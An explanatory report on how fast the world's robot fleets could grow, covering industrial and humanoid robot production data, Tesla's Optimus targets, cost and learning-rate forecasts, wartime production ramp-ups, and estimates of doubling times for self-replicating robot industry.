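# Physical limits on how fast robot fleets can grow

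## What is a robot fleet, and how large are today's fleets?

A robot fleet is the set of robots in use at a given time. The term can refer to the robots in one warehouse or one army, but forecasters of automation usually mean all the robots in the world. New robots join the fleet as factories build them, and old ones leave as they wear out. The fleet's size limits how much physical work machines can do in place of people. The subject matters more now because AI software good enough to run a general-purpose robot may well arrive before the robots do. A robot needs motors, gearboxes, magnets, copper, a battery, a factory to assemble it and electricity to run on, and the supply of each takes time to expand.

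About 5 million industrial robots, mostly jointed arms, now work in the world's factories, and that number grows by a little under 10% a year. There are only tens of thousands of humanoid robots, which are shaped roughly like people, but makers now ship three or four times as many each year as the year before.

### Stock, flow and doubling time

The number of robots in use, called the installed base, is a stock. The number factories make per year, called the production rate, is a flow. Each year, the stock changes by the number of robots added minus the number retired.

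A quantity that grows at a steady rate g per year, compounded continuously, has a doubling time (the time it takes to double) of 0.693/g years, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. A rate of 0.1 gives a doubling time of about seven years. A rate of 1.39 gives a doubling time of six months, so the quantity quadruples in a year.

A production rate can double much faster than a large, old stock, and industrial robots show why. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a September 2026 release from the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, reports that the stock reached 5 million in 2025, up 9% in a year, and that factories installed just over 600,000 new robots. The installation figure is close to a true count because the federation collects data from nearly all suppliers, but the stock figure is an estimate. A 9% rise is about 410,000 robots, so about 190,000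 old ones must have gone out of use.

If installations doubled every year from now on and 200,000 robots were retired each year, the stock would grow from 5 million to 6 million in 2026, 8.2 million in 2027 and 12.8 million in 2028. The stock would take more than two years to double for the first time, and by then factories would be making robots at eight times the 2025 rate.

A young fleet is not slowed in this way. If production has grown at a steady rate for long enough and few machines have worn out, the stock equals the production rate divided by the growth rate g, and both double in the same time. With a six-month doubling time, the whole fleet equals about nine months' output at the current rate. The industrial robot stock, by contrast, equals more than eight years' output at the 2025 rate.

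### The main kinds of robot

The International Organization for Standardization defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator with three or more axes, and a service robot as one that does useful tasks for people or equipment (quoted in International Federation of Robotics, 2026). The 5 million figure covers only industrial robots, so it excludes robot vacuum cleaners and drones.

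In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) sorted robots by body type instead. They work at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. For each type, they estimated the 2025 production rate and how quickly that rate had been doubling since 2022.

| Kind | Description | Production in 2025 | Doubling time of production, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | Body roughly like a person's | about 16,000 | 6 months |
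| Quadrupeds | Four-legged walking robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | Jointed arms, mainly in car and electronics plants | about 570,000 | 98 months (about 8 years) |
| Wheeled robots | Mostly robot vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 42 months (3.5 years) |
| Drones | Flying robots, civilian and military | about 16 million | 33 months (2.7 years) |

Unit counts are a crude measure of fleet size because a vacuum cleaner and a welding arm each count as one. The 33 million wheeled robots therefore represent far less labour than one might expect from the count. Machines for professional use are much scarcer. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), which carries another of the federation's releases, gives sales of almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, of which 117,500 were for transport and logistics.

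Arms are the oldest of the five. Annual output was already near today's order of magnitude in the 1990s, then stayed roughly flat until China's factory expansion set off new growth in the 2010s. Denain and Rivière take this as a sign that growth in a mature category can speed up again. The International Federation of Robotics counted just over 600,000 installations for 2025, slightly more than their estimate, which was published five months earlier. The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, which implies growth of about 7% a year and a doubling time of roughly ten years. Even ordinary automation has plenty of room to grow. The federation reports a world average of 152 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, compared with 1,066 in South Korea. If the rest of the world matched South Korea, the stock would be seven times as large.

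Quadrupeds show perhaps the most useful trend in the table. Their production has risen from a few thousand a year, and buyers mostly want them for inspection, security or surveillance. Low prices have helped. Chinese makers, led by Unitree with about 40% of the market, have undercut the American firm Boston Dynamics by over 90%, and an entry-level model costs around $1,600. The numbers of drones and wheeled robots are growing more slowly from very large bases, though some types have surged, such as military drones since the war in Ukraine and robotic lawn mowers.

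### Why the humanoid trend is a poor guide

Denain and Rivière extrapolated the six-month doubling time to 2031 and projected about 75 million humanoids worldwide, a number they call much more speculative than their projections for other types of robot.

Robot production is easier to multiply when it starts from a small base. Going from a few hundred robots a year to a few thousand takes some extra workshop space and a few more suppliers, while going from 500,000 a year to a million takes new factories and suppliers who can also double their output.

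The other reason is who buys them. Most humanoids can't yet do much useful work, so the customers are largely laboratories and people who want something to show. That kind of demand has a ceiling of its own, which has little to do with how many robots the world would want if they could stack shelves or lay bricks. So the trend could break in either direction: it could stall once the laboratories and event companies have what they need, or it could steepen if the machines became good workers. (How much production might speed up after such a demand shock is a separate question.)

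Data from two market research firms suggest that most humanoid robots are used for purposes other than factory and warehouse work, though their estimates differ. Counterpoint Research (2026) found that entertainment, performance, research and data production (recording movements to train later robots) still accounted for more than 60% of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026. Service and guidance accounted for about 19%, manufacturing 13%, and warehousing and logistics 5%. IDC (2026) had put more than 85% of deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours.

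TechNode (2026), however, reported that industrial and commercial applications made up more than 70% of first-half shipments, up from about 50% a year earlier. Much of the difference between the two counts probably comes from how they classify robots. AgiBot, the largest maker, supplies many of its small humanoids to China's entertainment rental market, and a robot rented out to dance in a shopping mall can be classed as either entertainment or commercial. Manufacturing's share is slightly higher by revenue than by units. Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots* puts it at 17% of 2025 sales revenue, still behind entertainment at 26% and data production at 22%.

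Still, Denain and Rivière point out that humanoids are scaling faster than many products did at a similar stage, and that makers have so far had little reason to invest in highly automated production lines or well-organised supply chains. If the robots become useful, makers will have more reason to invest, and that could keep the growth going for some time.

### Humanoid shipments up to December 2026

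The 2025 total depends on what one counts as a humanoid. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* matches Epoch AI's estimate. Omdia counted a little over 13,000 shipments, according to Fortune (2026). The International Federation of Robotics gives a figure of about 7,000 in a release carried by LiveNews.co.nz, because it includes only humanoids taller than 140 cm and meant for uses beyond research and entertainment. The federation's figure is the most relevant of the three to robots as workers, though the federation notes that many applications need a human operator at the controls.

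Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly 300% more than a year before. It counted over 16,000 more in the third quarter, bringing the year's total to more than 38,000 by the end of September, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) and Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Eastmoney noted that most of the added robots went to parks, shops and other public places where they serve consumers.

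Other firms' totals for the first half differ considerably. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global and more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance, the latter for Chinese vendors alone. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) reports nearly 25,000 from IDC, up 432% year on year. The growth rates differ less than the totals. The year-on-year figures imply a doubling time of a little over six months for Smart Analytics Global, about six for Counterpoint and about five for IDC.

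Growth may have slowed during 2026. Counterpoint Research's shipment figures averaged 11,000 a quarter in the first half and rose to 16,000 in the third quarter, a doubling time of about eight months. This is weak evidence of a trend because it compares only two points, and seasonal orders could distort it. But Counterpoint also projected just over 50,000 shipments for the full year, equivalent to a doubling time of about seven months. If fourth-quarter shipments only match the third quarter's, the total will be 54,000. Denain and Rivière likewise assumed, in their scenario for the coming years, that the doubling time would lengthen to about nine months by the end of 2027.

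Shipments also give a rough idea of the humanoid fleet's size. Counterpoint's figures of 16,000 shipped in 2025 and 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026 add up to 54,000, about 70% of them from 2026. Shipments from earlier years add little, and an unknown number of the robots shipped have broken down or are in storage. A fleet this young can still double about as fast as its production rate does, but the fleet of 5 million industrial robots can't.

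Company figures need the same care. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) gives a figure of 20,000 humanoids for AgiBot in September 2026, but this counts every one the company has ever made. AgiBot shipped 9,700 in the first half of the year.

### Tesla's line: capacity, targets and output

Readers most easily mistake capacity for production with Tesla's humanoid, Optimus. Capacity is the number of robots a line could build in a year if everything worked. A target is the number a company intends to build, usually by a set date, and neither figure counts toward the size of the fleet.

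Tesla began building its Optimus line in Fremont, California, after it closed the Model S and Model X car lines there. On 21 October 2026, chief executive Elon Musk told investors that "early production" had begun. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that the company has installed most of a line that can make 1 million robots a year, and that Musk expects reaching that rate to take "a year, maybe longer". One million a year is about twenty times the global shipments Counterpoint projects for 2026.

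Tesla's actual output of Optimus robots is unknown. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that Tesla's quarterly report gave no production figure and left the space for Optimus capacity blank. According to the article, Musk aims to start delivering robots to other companies around the end of 2027, with no large sales before then, and to reach 20,000 robots a week (about a million a year) no sooner than a year after the earnings call. A second line in Texas has a long-term target of 10 million a year. Optimus has around 10,000 parts, and Musk said that the slowest item in the supply chain will set the pace of production. The hands are the hardest piece of hardware.

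Tesla also wants to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots that will practise tasks repeatedly to produce training data. These robots would count in the installed base but do no paid work. Their number would be comparable to the total AgiBot had made by September.

Tesla's record so far is a reason to discount the dates. Musk had predicted 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025, a number Tesla probably did not reach, according to The Verge's *Tesla says production-ready Optimus robot is coming soon*. By Omdia's count, reported in Fortune, Tesla shipped a few hundred at most that year. Tesla itself cautions in its *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) that production rates depend on, among other things, equipment uptime, component supply, factory upgrades and regulation.

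### Why AI forecasters follow these numbers

A developer can copy a trained robot-control program to another machine almost instantly, but each new robot body has to be manufactured, as Denain and Rivière stress. An AI system could therefore become capable of most manual work years before enough robots existed to do much of it. The fleet's growth rate determines how soon AI can have large effects on construction, mining and manufacturing, and on military power to the extent that it depends on how many drones and vehicles a country can field and replace. Billions of people do physical work, and going from about 50,000 humanoids to 1 billion takes a little over 14 doublings. That would take about seven years at today's six-month doubling time, about 14 years if each doubling took a year, and more than a century at the eight-year doubling time of industrial arms.

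## How long would growth take if people build the robots?

The simplest forecasts assume that people keep designing, building and staffing the factories without much help from the robots. Production then grows as it has in other industries, perhaps faster if demand is very strong.

### From production rate to total output

Suppose factories make P robots a year now and the production rate doubles every T years, so that after t years it is P × 2^(t/T). Integrating that rate over n doublings gives the total number of robots made:

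total output = P × T/0.693 × (2^n − 1)

Makers will ship roughly 50,000 humanoids in 2026, so we can use that number for P. If production doubles every year, P × T/0.693 is about 72,000. One billion is about 13,900 times that, so reaching it takes 13.8 doublings, or 13.8 years. The table gives the same calculation for three doubling times.

| Doubling time of production | Years to make 1 billion robots | Robots made per year by then | Robots per year needed for a fleet of 1 billion if each lasts 3 years |
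|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7.4 | 1.39 billion | 1.41 billion |
| 1 year | 13.8 | 690 million | 790 million |
| 2 years | 25.5 | 350 million | 540 million |

The starting point matters much less than the doubling time. Starting with ten times the annual production saves only 3.3 doublings, or 20 months if production doubles every six months. But a short doubling time requires a huge industry by the end. To finish in about seven years, factories would have to reach 1.4 billion robots a year, roughly fifteen times the number of cars the world makes now.

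The times in the table assume that no robot wears out. If each robot lasts L years, the fleet consists of the robots made in the past L years. For a fleet that steadily doubles every T years, that equals the current production rate × T/0.693 × (1 − 2^(−L/T)). If robots last three years and the fleet doubles every six months, fewer than 2% of the robots ever made have retired, because most were made recently. If the fleet doubles every two years, 35% have retired. Factories then need to make 55% more robots a year to support a fleet of the same size, so the fleet reaches a billion about 15 months later than the table shows.

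Wear matters most once growth ends. A constant fleet of N robots that each last L years needs N/L replacements a year. A billion robots would therefore need about 333 million replacements a year if each lasted three years, or 100 million if each lasted ten.

### Todd's estimate: a billion robots a year within five years

Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025) forecasts much faster growth. Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, assumes that robots have become good enough to replace people in many physical jobs. He then estimates what they would cost and how many the world could make.

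Todd starts from a price of about $100,000 and production of perhaps 10,000 humanoids a year. Solar power became about 20% cheaper with each doubling of production, and estimates for other industries range from 5% to 40%, so he takes 20% as a reasonable middle value. Ten doublings multiply production by about 1,000 and cost by 0.8^10, or 0.107. A robot would then cost roughly $10,000, about as much as making a car. Since a humanoid contains only about a tenth of a car's materials, he thinks the cost could eventually fall another tenfold, to $1,000. He doubles this to $2,000 in case the parts for fine movement stay hard to make.

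A $10,000 robot that works around the clock for three years runs for about 26,000 hours, so the hardware costs about $0.40 an hour. A $2,000 robot would cost $0.08 an hour. Maintenance at a third of the purchase price per year roughly doubles these figures, and electricity adds about $0.03. Running the AI might cost $10 an hour at first, but Todd expects algorithms to become about three times as efficient each year, which would make this cost negligible within six years. The total would then be under $1 an hour, and plausibly under $0.20. He estimates that this is 10 to 100 times less than a worker costs in a rich country, and concludes that demand could quickly reach a billion robots a year.

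Todd estimates supply from the weight of material that the car industry handles. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at about 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg. If car plants switched to 80 kg robots and handled half that weight, they would make 844 million a year, which he rounds to a billion. Car companies switched to making planes and tanks within a few years in the Second World War, so he thinks the change could take less than five years.

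Todd offers this as an order-of-magnitude estimate and gives slower alternatives. Without the car plants, production that doubled every year would take 17 years to go from 10,000 robots a year to a billion. He treats growth of 30% a year, which many large companies have sustained, as a lower bound, and at that rate the same increase would take 44 years.

The five-year figure requires production to grow tenfold every year, a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Even from the 2026 base of 50,000, it requires sevenfold growth every year. When Todd shared the estimate on the forum LessWrong, under the title *Once robots can do physical jobs*, a commenter made a similar point, recalling that US combat aircraft production grew about tenfold in one or two years early in the war, then slowed to roughly a doubling each year. Todd agreed that five years of tenfold growth was a lot, and that wartime industry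 hadn't quite managed it.

### Would robots get cheaper that fast?

Todd's 20% is what economists call a learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls with each doubling of cumulative production (all the units ever made). *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) gives the usual form, in which unit cost is proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −α, so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−α). The pattern is called Wright's law because Theodore Wright described it for aircraft in 1936. Todd counts doublings of annual production instead, but under steady exponential growth both double in the same amount of time.

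The robot's cost depends heavily on the assumed learning rate. After ten doublings, it would be $60,000 at a rate of 5% and $600 at 40%.

Products often get cheaper as output rises, but production experience may not be the only cause, because low prices also attract buyers and technology improves over time anyway. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used the Second World War to separate these effects. Demand for weapons depended much more on military needs than on price, and output rose steeply and then fell, so experience did not grow in step with time as it usually does. At Ford, for example, the labour needed for each M-20 armoured car kept falling after monthly production had dropped. Across hundreds of military products, Lafond and colleagues attributed about half the fall in costs to production experience and half to a general trend over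 time. The effect of experience varied widely between products.

If robots followed the same split, ten doublings within a few years would cut their cost to about a third instead of a tenth. A $33,000 robot would still cost only about $1.25 an hour before maintenance. But a rush of orders may also make factories more productive. In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2024) found that wartime demand raised productivity in US aircraft plants mainly where capacity was tightest. Those plants improved their methods, outsourced work and reduced absenteeism. Todd's starting price may also be too high by now. Metaculus forecasters give a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn tasks from video will be on sale for under $20,000 before 2030 (*Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*).

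Maintenance could be a bigger problem. One LessWrong commenter calculated that a car running 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years, 22 times the American average, and so put yearly maintenance at about 220% of the purchase price. For a $10,000 robot, that is $2.50 an hour. Todd replied that his hardware costs might be too low by a factor of two. With either the higher hardware price or the higher maintenance alone, a robot would still be far cheaper than a worker in a rich country. With both, a $33,000 robot with 220% maintenance would cost about $9.50 an hour. At that price robots would compete with low-paid workers in rich countries but would not be ten times cheaper, and early demand would be much weaker than Todd supposes.

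### Could car plants make them?

Several commenters doubted that weight is a good measure of how hard a robot is to make. A humanoid has far more motors and joints per kilogram than a car, so each kilogram needs more machine time. One commenter suggested doubling the assumed processing per kilogram. Todd accepted the factor of two and said he should have included it, but noted that lighter parts are easier to handle and that many robots would be smaller or not humanoid. He answered the objection that people would still want cars by saying that converting half the plants would still produce half a billion robots a year.

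He is right that neither change alone changes the answer by an order of magnitude, but together they reduce production from 844 million robots a year to about 210 million. If each robot lasts three years, that supports a fleet of about 630 million.

A reader of Todd's newsletter made the more basic objection that the assembly plant is rarely the bottleneck. A car factory depends on layers of suppliers that may fill a whole region, and a shortage of one part can stop the line. The reader thought robots had more in common with surgical robots and chipmaking equipment, which need tight tolerances and individual calibration, and expected the step from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years. That estimate seems too pessimistic, partly because the reader was picturing a machine with 240 independent movements, far more than today's typical humanoid has. Another commenter, on LessWrong, argued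 that cars and humanoids use much the same kinds of batteries, motors, chips and sensors, and pointed out that Tesla makes both.

The wartime conversion that Todd cites also relied on new plants. Wanek (2026), in *Arsenal in Transition*, a history of how US car makers switched to weapons, reports that early estimates of how much of the industry's capacity could be adapted ranged from 15% to 50%. The car makers' own estimates were at the low end, and a senior War Department official later said their data had been inaccurate. In October 1941, the car makers planned to do 62% of their defence work in new, government-funded plants and the rest in converted ones. Trucks and jeeps came mostly from existing plants because they resembled cars. Tanks needed different buildings and layouts, and two new plants made over 40% of all US tanks.

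Tooling caused further delay. Ford had to design 8,128 new machine tools to make aircraft engines, and the small firms that supplied most machine tools took six to twelve months to deliver. Designs also kept changing, and Ford spent 290,000 hours retooling for 372 changes to the original design of the B-24 bomber alone. Humanoids are small enough to build in ordinary car plants, so floor space should be less of a problem than it was for tanks, but new tooling and frequent redesigns could slow robot makers just as much.

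### How fast production grew in past demand shocks

Denain and Rivière more directly compared yearly growth before and after shocks that forced a rapid increase in the production of complex goods. A multiple of 2 means that production doubled each year. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

| Case | Yearly multiple before | Yearly multiple after | After divided by before | Doubling time after |
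|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5 months |
| World first-person-view (FPV) drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |

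They concluded that demand shocks speed up growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. Soviet tanks are at the bottom of that range and US fighters at the top. Synthetic rubber is far above it, but that industry started from almost nothing and took four years to build, even with massive government funding. FPV drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from an onboard camera, are below the range.

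In their scenario for humanoids, the shock comes at the end of 2027, when factories are making about 200,000 a year and production is doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying that growth factor by 1.4 gives 3.5-fold growth a year, and multiplying it by 2.2 gives 5.5-fold. After three years, production reaches about 9 million a year in the slower case and 34 million in the faster one, in line with their rounded range of 10–30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. The same method gives 15–60 million quadrupeds a year.

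If there is no shock and the nine-month doubling time stays the same, humanoid production would reach only about 3 million a year. The 23 participants in Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) expect a similarly modest scale, with total sales of about 3.5 million humanoid robots for domestic tasks before 2031.

The top of the 10–30 million range is somewhat doubtful because it relies on growth of 5.5-fold a year, which is faster than any case in the table. That rate comes from taking the acceleration in fighter plane production, which had been growing 25% a year, and applying it to a product already growing six times as fast. If humanoid production instead grew at the rates seen after past shocks, it would rise in three years from 200,000 a year to about 1 million at the pace of artillery shells, 4.4 million at that of US fighters and 18 million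 at that of US tanks. Denain and Rivière's separate estimate, based on factories and parts, is also lower than their historical one.

### Is wartime growth too fast or too slow a guide?

Wartime governments had powers that robot makers would lack. In early 1942 the US government ordered an end to passenger car production, and by July about 95% of the car industry was doing defence work, according to Wanek. The government also decided who got scarce materials. A peacetime robot industry would have to outbid other buyers for steel, machine tools and workers while people kept buying cars.

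The prospect of profit might drive some of the expansion that government drove in the war. Todd expected profit margins of 90–99% at first, though he thought incentives and coordination had probably been stronger in the war. Denain and Rivière note that robots able to replace much manual labour could be worth far more than anything in their table. Car makers in 1940 also had reasons to hold back that might not apply to robot makers. They were selling plenty of cars and feared paying for factories that would have little use after the war. Machine tool firms worried that overexpansion would bankrupt them. Robot makers who expected demand to last for decades would have less reason to wait for government money.

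The tank figures probably understate what industry could do. US factories made 331 tanks in 1940, 4,052 in 1941, 24,997 in 1942 and 29,497 in 1943. That averages the 4.47-fold yearly growth in the table, but production grew twelvefold in the first year, sixfold in the second and only 18% in the third. By 1943 the plants could make 7,705 tanks a month, but output peaked at about 4,000 because the army needed fewer than planned. Supply problems also limited production. In November 1942 a shortage of steel tracks kept more than 10,000 tanks from being finished on time.

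Recent figures from Ukraine suggest that the table's drone case is also too slow. Denain and Rivière describe FPV production rising from artisan workshops to over 2 million a year, but RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* gives 8–9 million for Ukraine alone in 2026. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports a target of 20 million for drones of all kinds. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that deliveries under contracts from Ukraine's defence procurement agency were almost 3.7 times as high as in the same period of 2025. That would imply a doubling time of about six months, though deliveries to one buyer can grow faster than production. Small drones are also much easier to assemble than humanoids.

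A ramp-up can fail even when the buyer is willing to pay and the product is far simpler than a robot, as with the US Army's 155 mm artillery shells. The Army spent $469 million on a plant in Mesquite, Texas, that had made no metal shell parts two years after its construction (CBS News, *Defense watchdog finds new 155mm artillery plant failed to produce parts*, 2026). Peck (2026), in *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155-mm ammo production*, also attributes the Army's missed production plans to manufacturing problems.

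These cases make doubling times of six to sixteen months believable for a few years after a demand shock. They offer less support for the longer period of growth needed to reach a billion robots. US warplane production rose about a hundredfold in five years, from 921 in 1939 to 96,318 in 1944, according to Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes*. Humanoid production would have to grow several thousandfold from its 2026 level.

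Even if Denain and Rivière's figure of 10–30 million a year proved right, the humanoid fleet would be only about 8–18 million at the end of 2030. If production then doubled every year and no robots wore out, the fleet would pass a billion between mid-2035 and early 2037, seven and a half to nine years after the demand shock.

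## How fast could robots double if they build one another?

Factories that need human staff can expand only while there are people to work in them. If robots could do the mining, smelting, machining and assembly, a larger fleet would build more robots each year, and growth would compound as long as materials and energy lasted.

### Self-replication belongs to a whole set of factories

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect a large array of machines in many factories, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, until the array can produce everything it contains, so no single robot would have to copy itself. They call the paper a rough research note and wrote it for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.

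In the 1940s and 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of how a machine could copy itself. He imagined a machine surrounded by a "sea" of spare parts. It reads instructions from a tape, picks up parts until it finds each one it needs, and joins them into a duplicate. Then it copies the tape into the duplicate and switches it on.

NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) noted that this machine is supplied with parts that are already highly finished. In the extreme case, a robot could "reproduce" just by inserting a fuse into an otherwise complete robot. A replication time therefore means little until one knows what the system gets from outside. The NASA study used the term "closure" for a system's ability to make all its own parts, supply its own energy and control its own work. Earlier studies of space factories had put achievable closure at 90–96%.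 The rest would be "vitamin parts" from Earth, such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

Vitamin parts can limit growth on Earth too. Suppose robots made 95% of each new robot and people made the other 5% in factories whose output doubled every eight years. Once any surplus of the human-made parts ran out, robot production would also double every eight years, unless someone redesigned the robot or automated production of those parts.

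### NASA's lunar factory

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) traces NASA's interest to a 1979 workshop that considered making a million tons of solar cells on the Moon. The participants calculated that 100 tons of ordinary machinery would take 6,000 years. If the machinery could also copy itself, the job would take less than 20 years.

A ten-week study in 1980 sketched such a factory. A 100-ton "seed" would land on the Moon, unpack its robots, pave a platform 120 metres across and build a roof of solar cells. It would then mine lunar soil, extract the useful elements, and cast and assemble parts. The team assumed the seed could make another 100 tons of its own components in one working year.

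The team chose that one-year replication time as a reasonable trial value, then estimated the machinery needed to achieve it. The estimates ranged from 63 to 146 tons and from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts. The design is therefore consistent with replication in one year, but it isn't evidence that this is achievable. The team's growth table also counts each working year as two calendar years. On that schedule, one seed becomes 512 after 20 calendar years.

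The *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) describes a more optimistic plan from another group, a 37-ton lunar installation that would copy its main machines in 90 days. Nobody has built either factory. According to Freitas and Merkle, NASA's incoming leadership chose not to fund the self-replication plan.

### Before the robots: AI directing human workers

Davidson and Hadshar think physical production could speed up before robots are good enough to replace human workers, because AI would direct those workers first. They might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could advise them moment by moment, improve factory processes and coordinate large projects.

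They estimate that output could rise about tenfold. Individual workers would become twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and the number of manual workers would double as people left office jobs that AI had taken over. They base the first two factors on existing differences. The best workers in a firm produce perhaps 1.5 to 2 times the average, and the top firms are about three times as productive as average.

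The doubling of the workforce is the weakest part. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out that manual workers already far outnumber knowledge workers worldwide. A tenfold rise in output would also need far more steel, electricity and machine time, and cutting waste through better instructions would supply only some of that. Another critic, David Manheim, thought the estimate might be too low, because it assumes productivity is normally distributed and so leaves out rare workers who are many times better than the rest. Todd replied that studies of most jobs find roughly normal distributions.

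Even if the full tenfold gain is possible, it happens only once. It equals 3.3 doublings of output, after which growth again depends on adding workers or replacing them with machines.

### Factory capital divided by yearly output

To estimate how fast robots could double after that, Davidson and Hadshar first ask how long today's factories would take to produce their own value in new equipment:

doubling time ≈ value of physical capital / value added per year

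Value added is what a factory's output sells for minus the cost of the materials and services it buys. For US manufacturing in 2022, the note gives capital of $5.4 billion and value added of $2.6 billion. Both figures should be in trillions, but dividing capital by value added still gives about 2.1 years. The note's summary table prints this fraction upside down, though the worked calculation has it the right way round.

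This ratio is the doubling time if new machines sit idle until the whole stock has doubled. If they started work immediately and reinvested everything they made, capital would grow at 2.6/5.4, or 0.48 a year, and double in 0.693 × 2.1 = 1.44 years. If each new machine took a year to start producing, the doubling time would be about two years again. With no delay but 8% of the capital wearing out each year, doubling would take 1.7 years.

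Davidson and Hadshar adjust the two-year figure further. The simple ratio ignores human labour, which accounts for very roughly half the cost of making physical capital. They expect robots to cost less than human labour, and think running factories day and night would more than offset the cost of the robots. They then divide the doubling time by two to four because they expect AI to manage production better than people do, which gives about a year or less.

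Running day and night would probably add less output than it seems in some of the most important industries, since steelworks and chemical plants already run around the clock. The ratio also averages over all manufacturing, including breweries and drug companies, whose products can't become factory equipment, and it leaves out the mines and power stations that supply the factories. These problems don't all bias the starting figure of two years in the same direction, but they make it much less reliable than its official data suggest.

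### How soon a robot pays for itself

Davidson and Hadshar's other estimate starts with a single humanoid. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night might do three times as much work, and good direction by AI might double that, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If the robot costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. With continuous reinvestment, a fleet of such robots would double in three and a half months.

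The result depends heavily on both numbers. Without the doubling for good direction, payback takes ten months. Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, gets only six weeks in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), because he assumes a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock.

Davidson and Hadshar lengthen their five-month doubling time for two reasons. The first is the cost of new factories. A robot's price today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, because the maker can recover that cost over, say, ten years of production. If the fleet has to double every year, the robots made in one year must cover the whole cost, so the factory cost per robot is ten times as high. For a two-year doubling time, it is five times as high.

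They judge that a doubling time of two years is long enough to allow for this, since a robot earns about five times as much in two years as in five months. Payback takes the full two years only if factories account for the entire cost of a robot. If factories account for a fifth of the $100,000 cost, payback takes about 1.1 years, and if they account for half, it takes about 1.5 years.

The other reason is how fast factories would have to be built. A factory usually takes one to two years to build, and Davidson and Hadshar say that a five-month doubling time would require building one in weeks, about 50 times as fast. That seems too strict, because a two-month build would leave three months for production and require a speed-up of only 6 to 12 times. Still, two months would be much faster than the best current practice. Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days, according to Binder's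 *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*.

Together, these adjustments raise the estimate to one to two years. Davidson and Hadshar then suggest halving it, to about one year or less, because they assume that half the cost of a robot now pays for human planning, engineering and other mental work that AI could do cheaply. They trust this method less than the one based on factory capital. In the main text they say that doubling might take on the order of a year, but they close the appendix with "a few years". As precedents, they cite solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, all of which have doubled about every two years.

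A robot fleet can take a year to double even if each robot pays for itself in months, because each new robot also needs buildings and equipment. US manufacturing employed about 13 million people in 2022, with roughly $415,000 of buildings and equipment per worker, and each worker added about $200,000 of value a year. A $100,000 robot with the same buildings and equipment would require $515,000 of capital. Even if the robot tripled the workplace's output by working all night, recovering that sum would take about ten months. It would take longer in a plant that already ran more than one shift.

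### How growth could speed up

With fixed technology and no shortages, the fleet's growth rate would stay the same. But robots might get cheaper as more are made. Davidson and Hadshar reason that if the same factories and labour could make twice as many robots, the growth rate would double.

They collected estimates of how many times production must double before cost halves. The estimates range from 1 to 2.5 for hardware industries, 2 to 5 for mostly electrical products and 2 to 10 for energy. The figure for the whole economy is 3, close to what Todd's 20% learning rate implies. They conclude that the robot growth rate would probably double after every one to five doublings of the fleet.

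They also list a figure of 0.2 for computer chips, which would mean explosive acceleration. They treat it as an outlier, and it isn't really comparable with the industry figures because the underlying study measures cumulative research spending instead of units made. A LessWrong commenter gave a more typical estimate that chip costs fall by 20–30% with each doubling of cumulative production, which would halve costs after two or three doublings.

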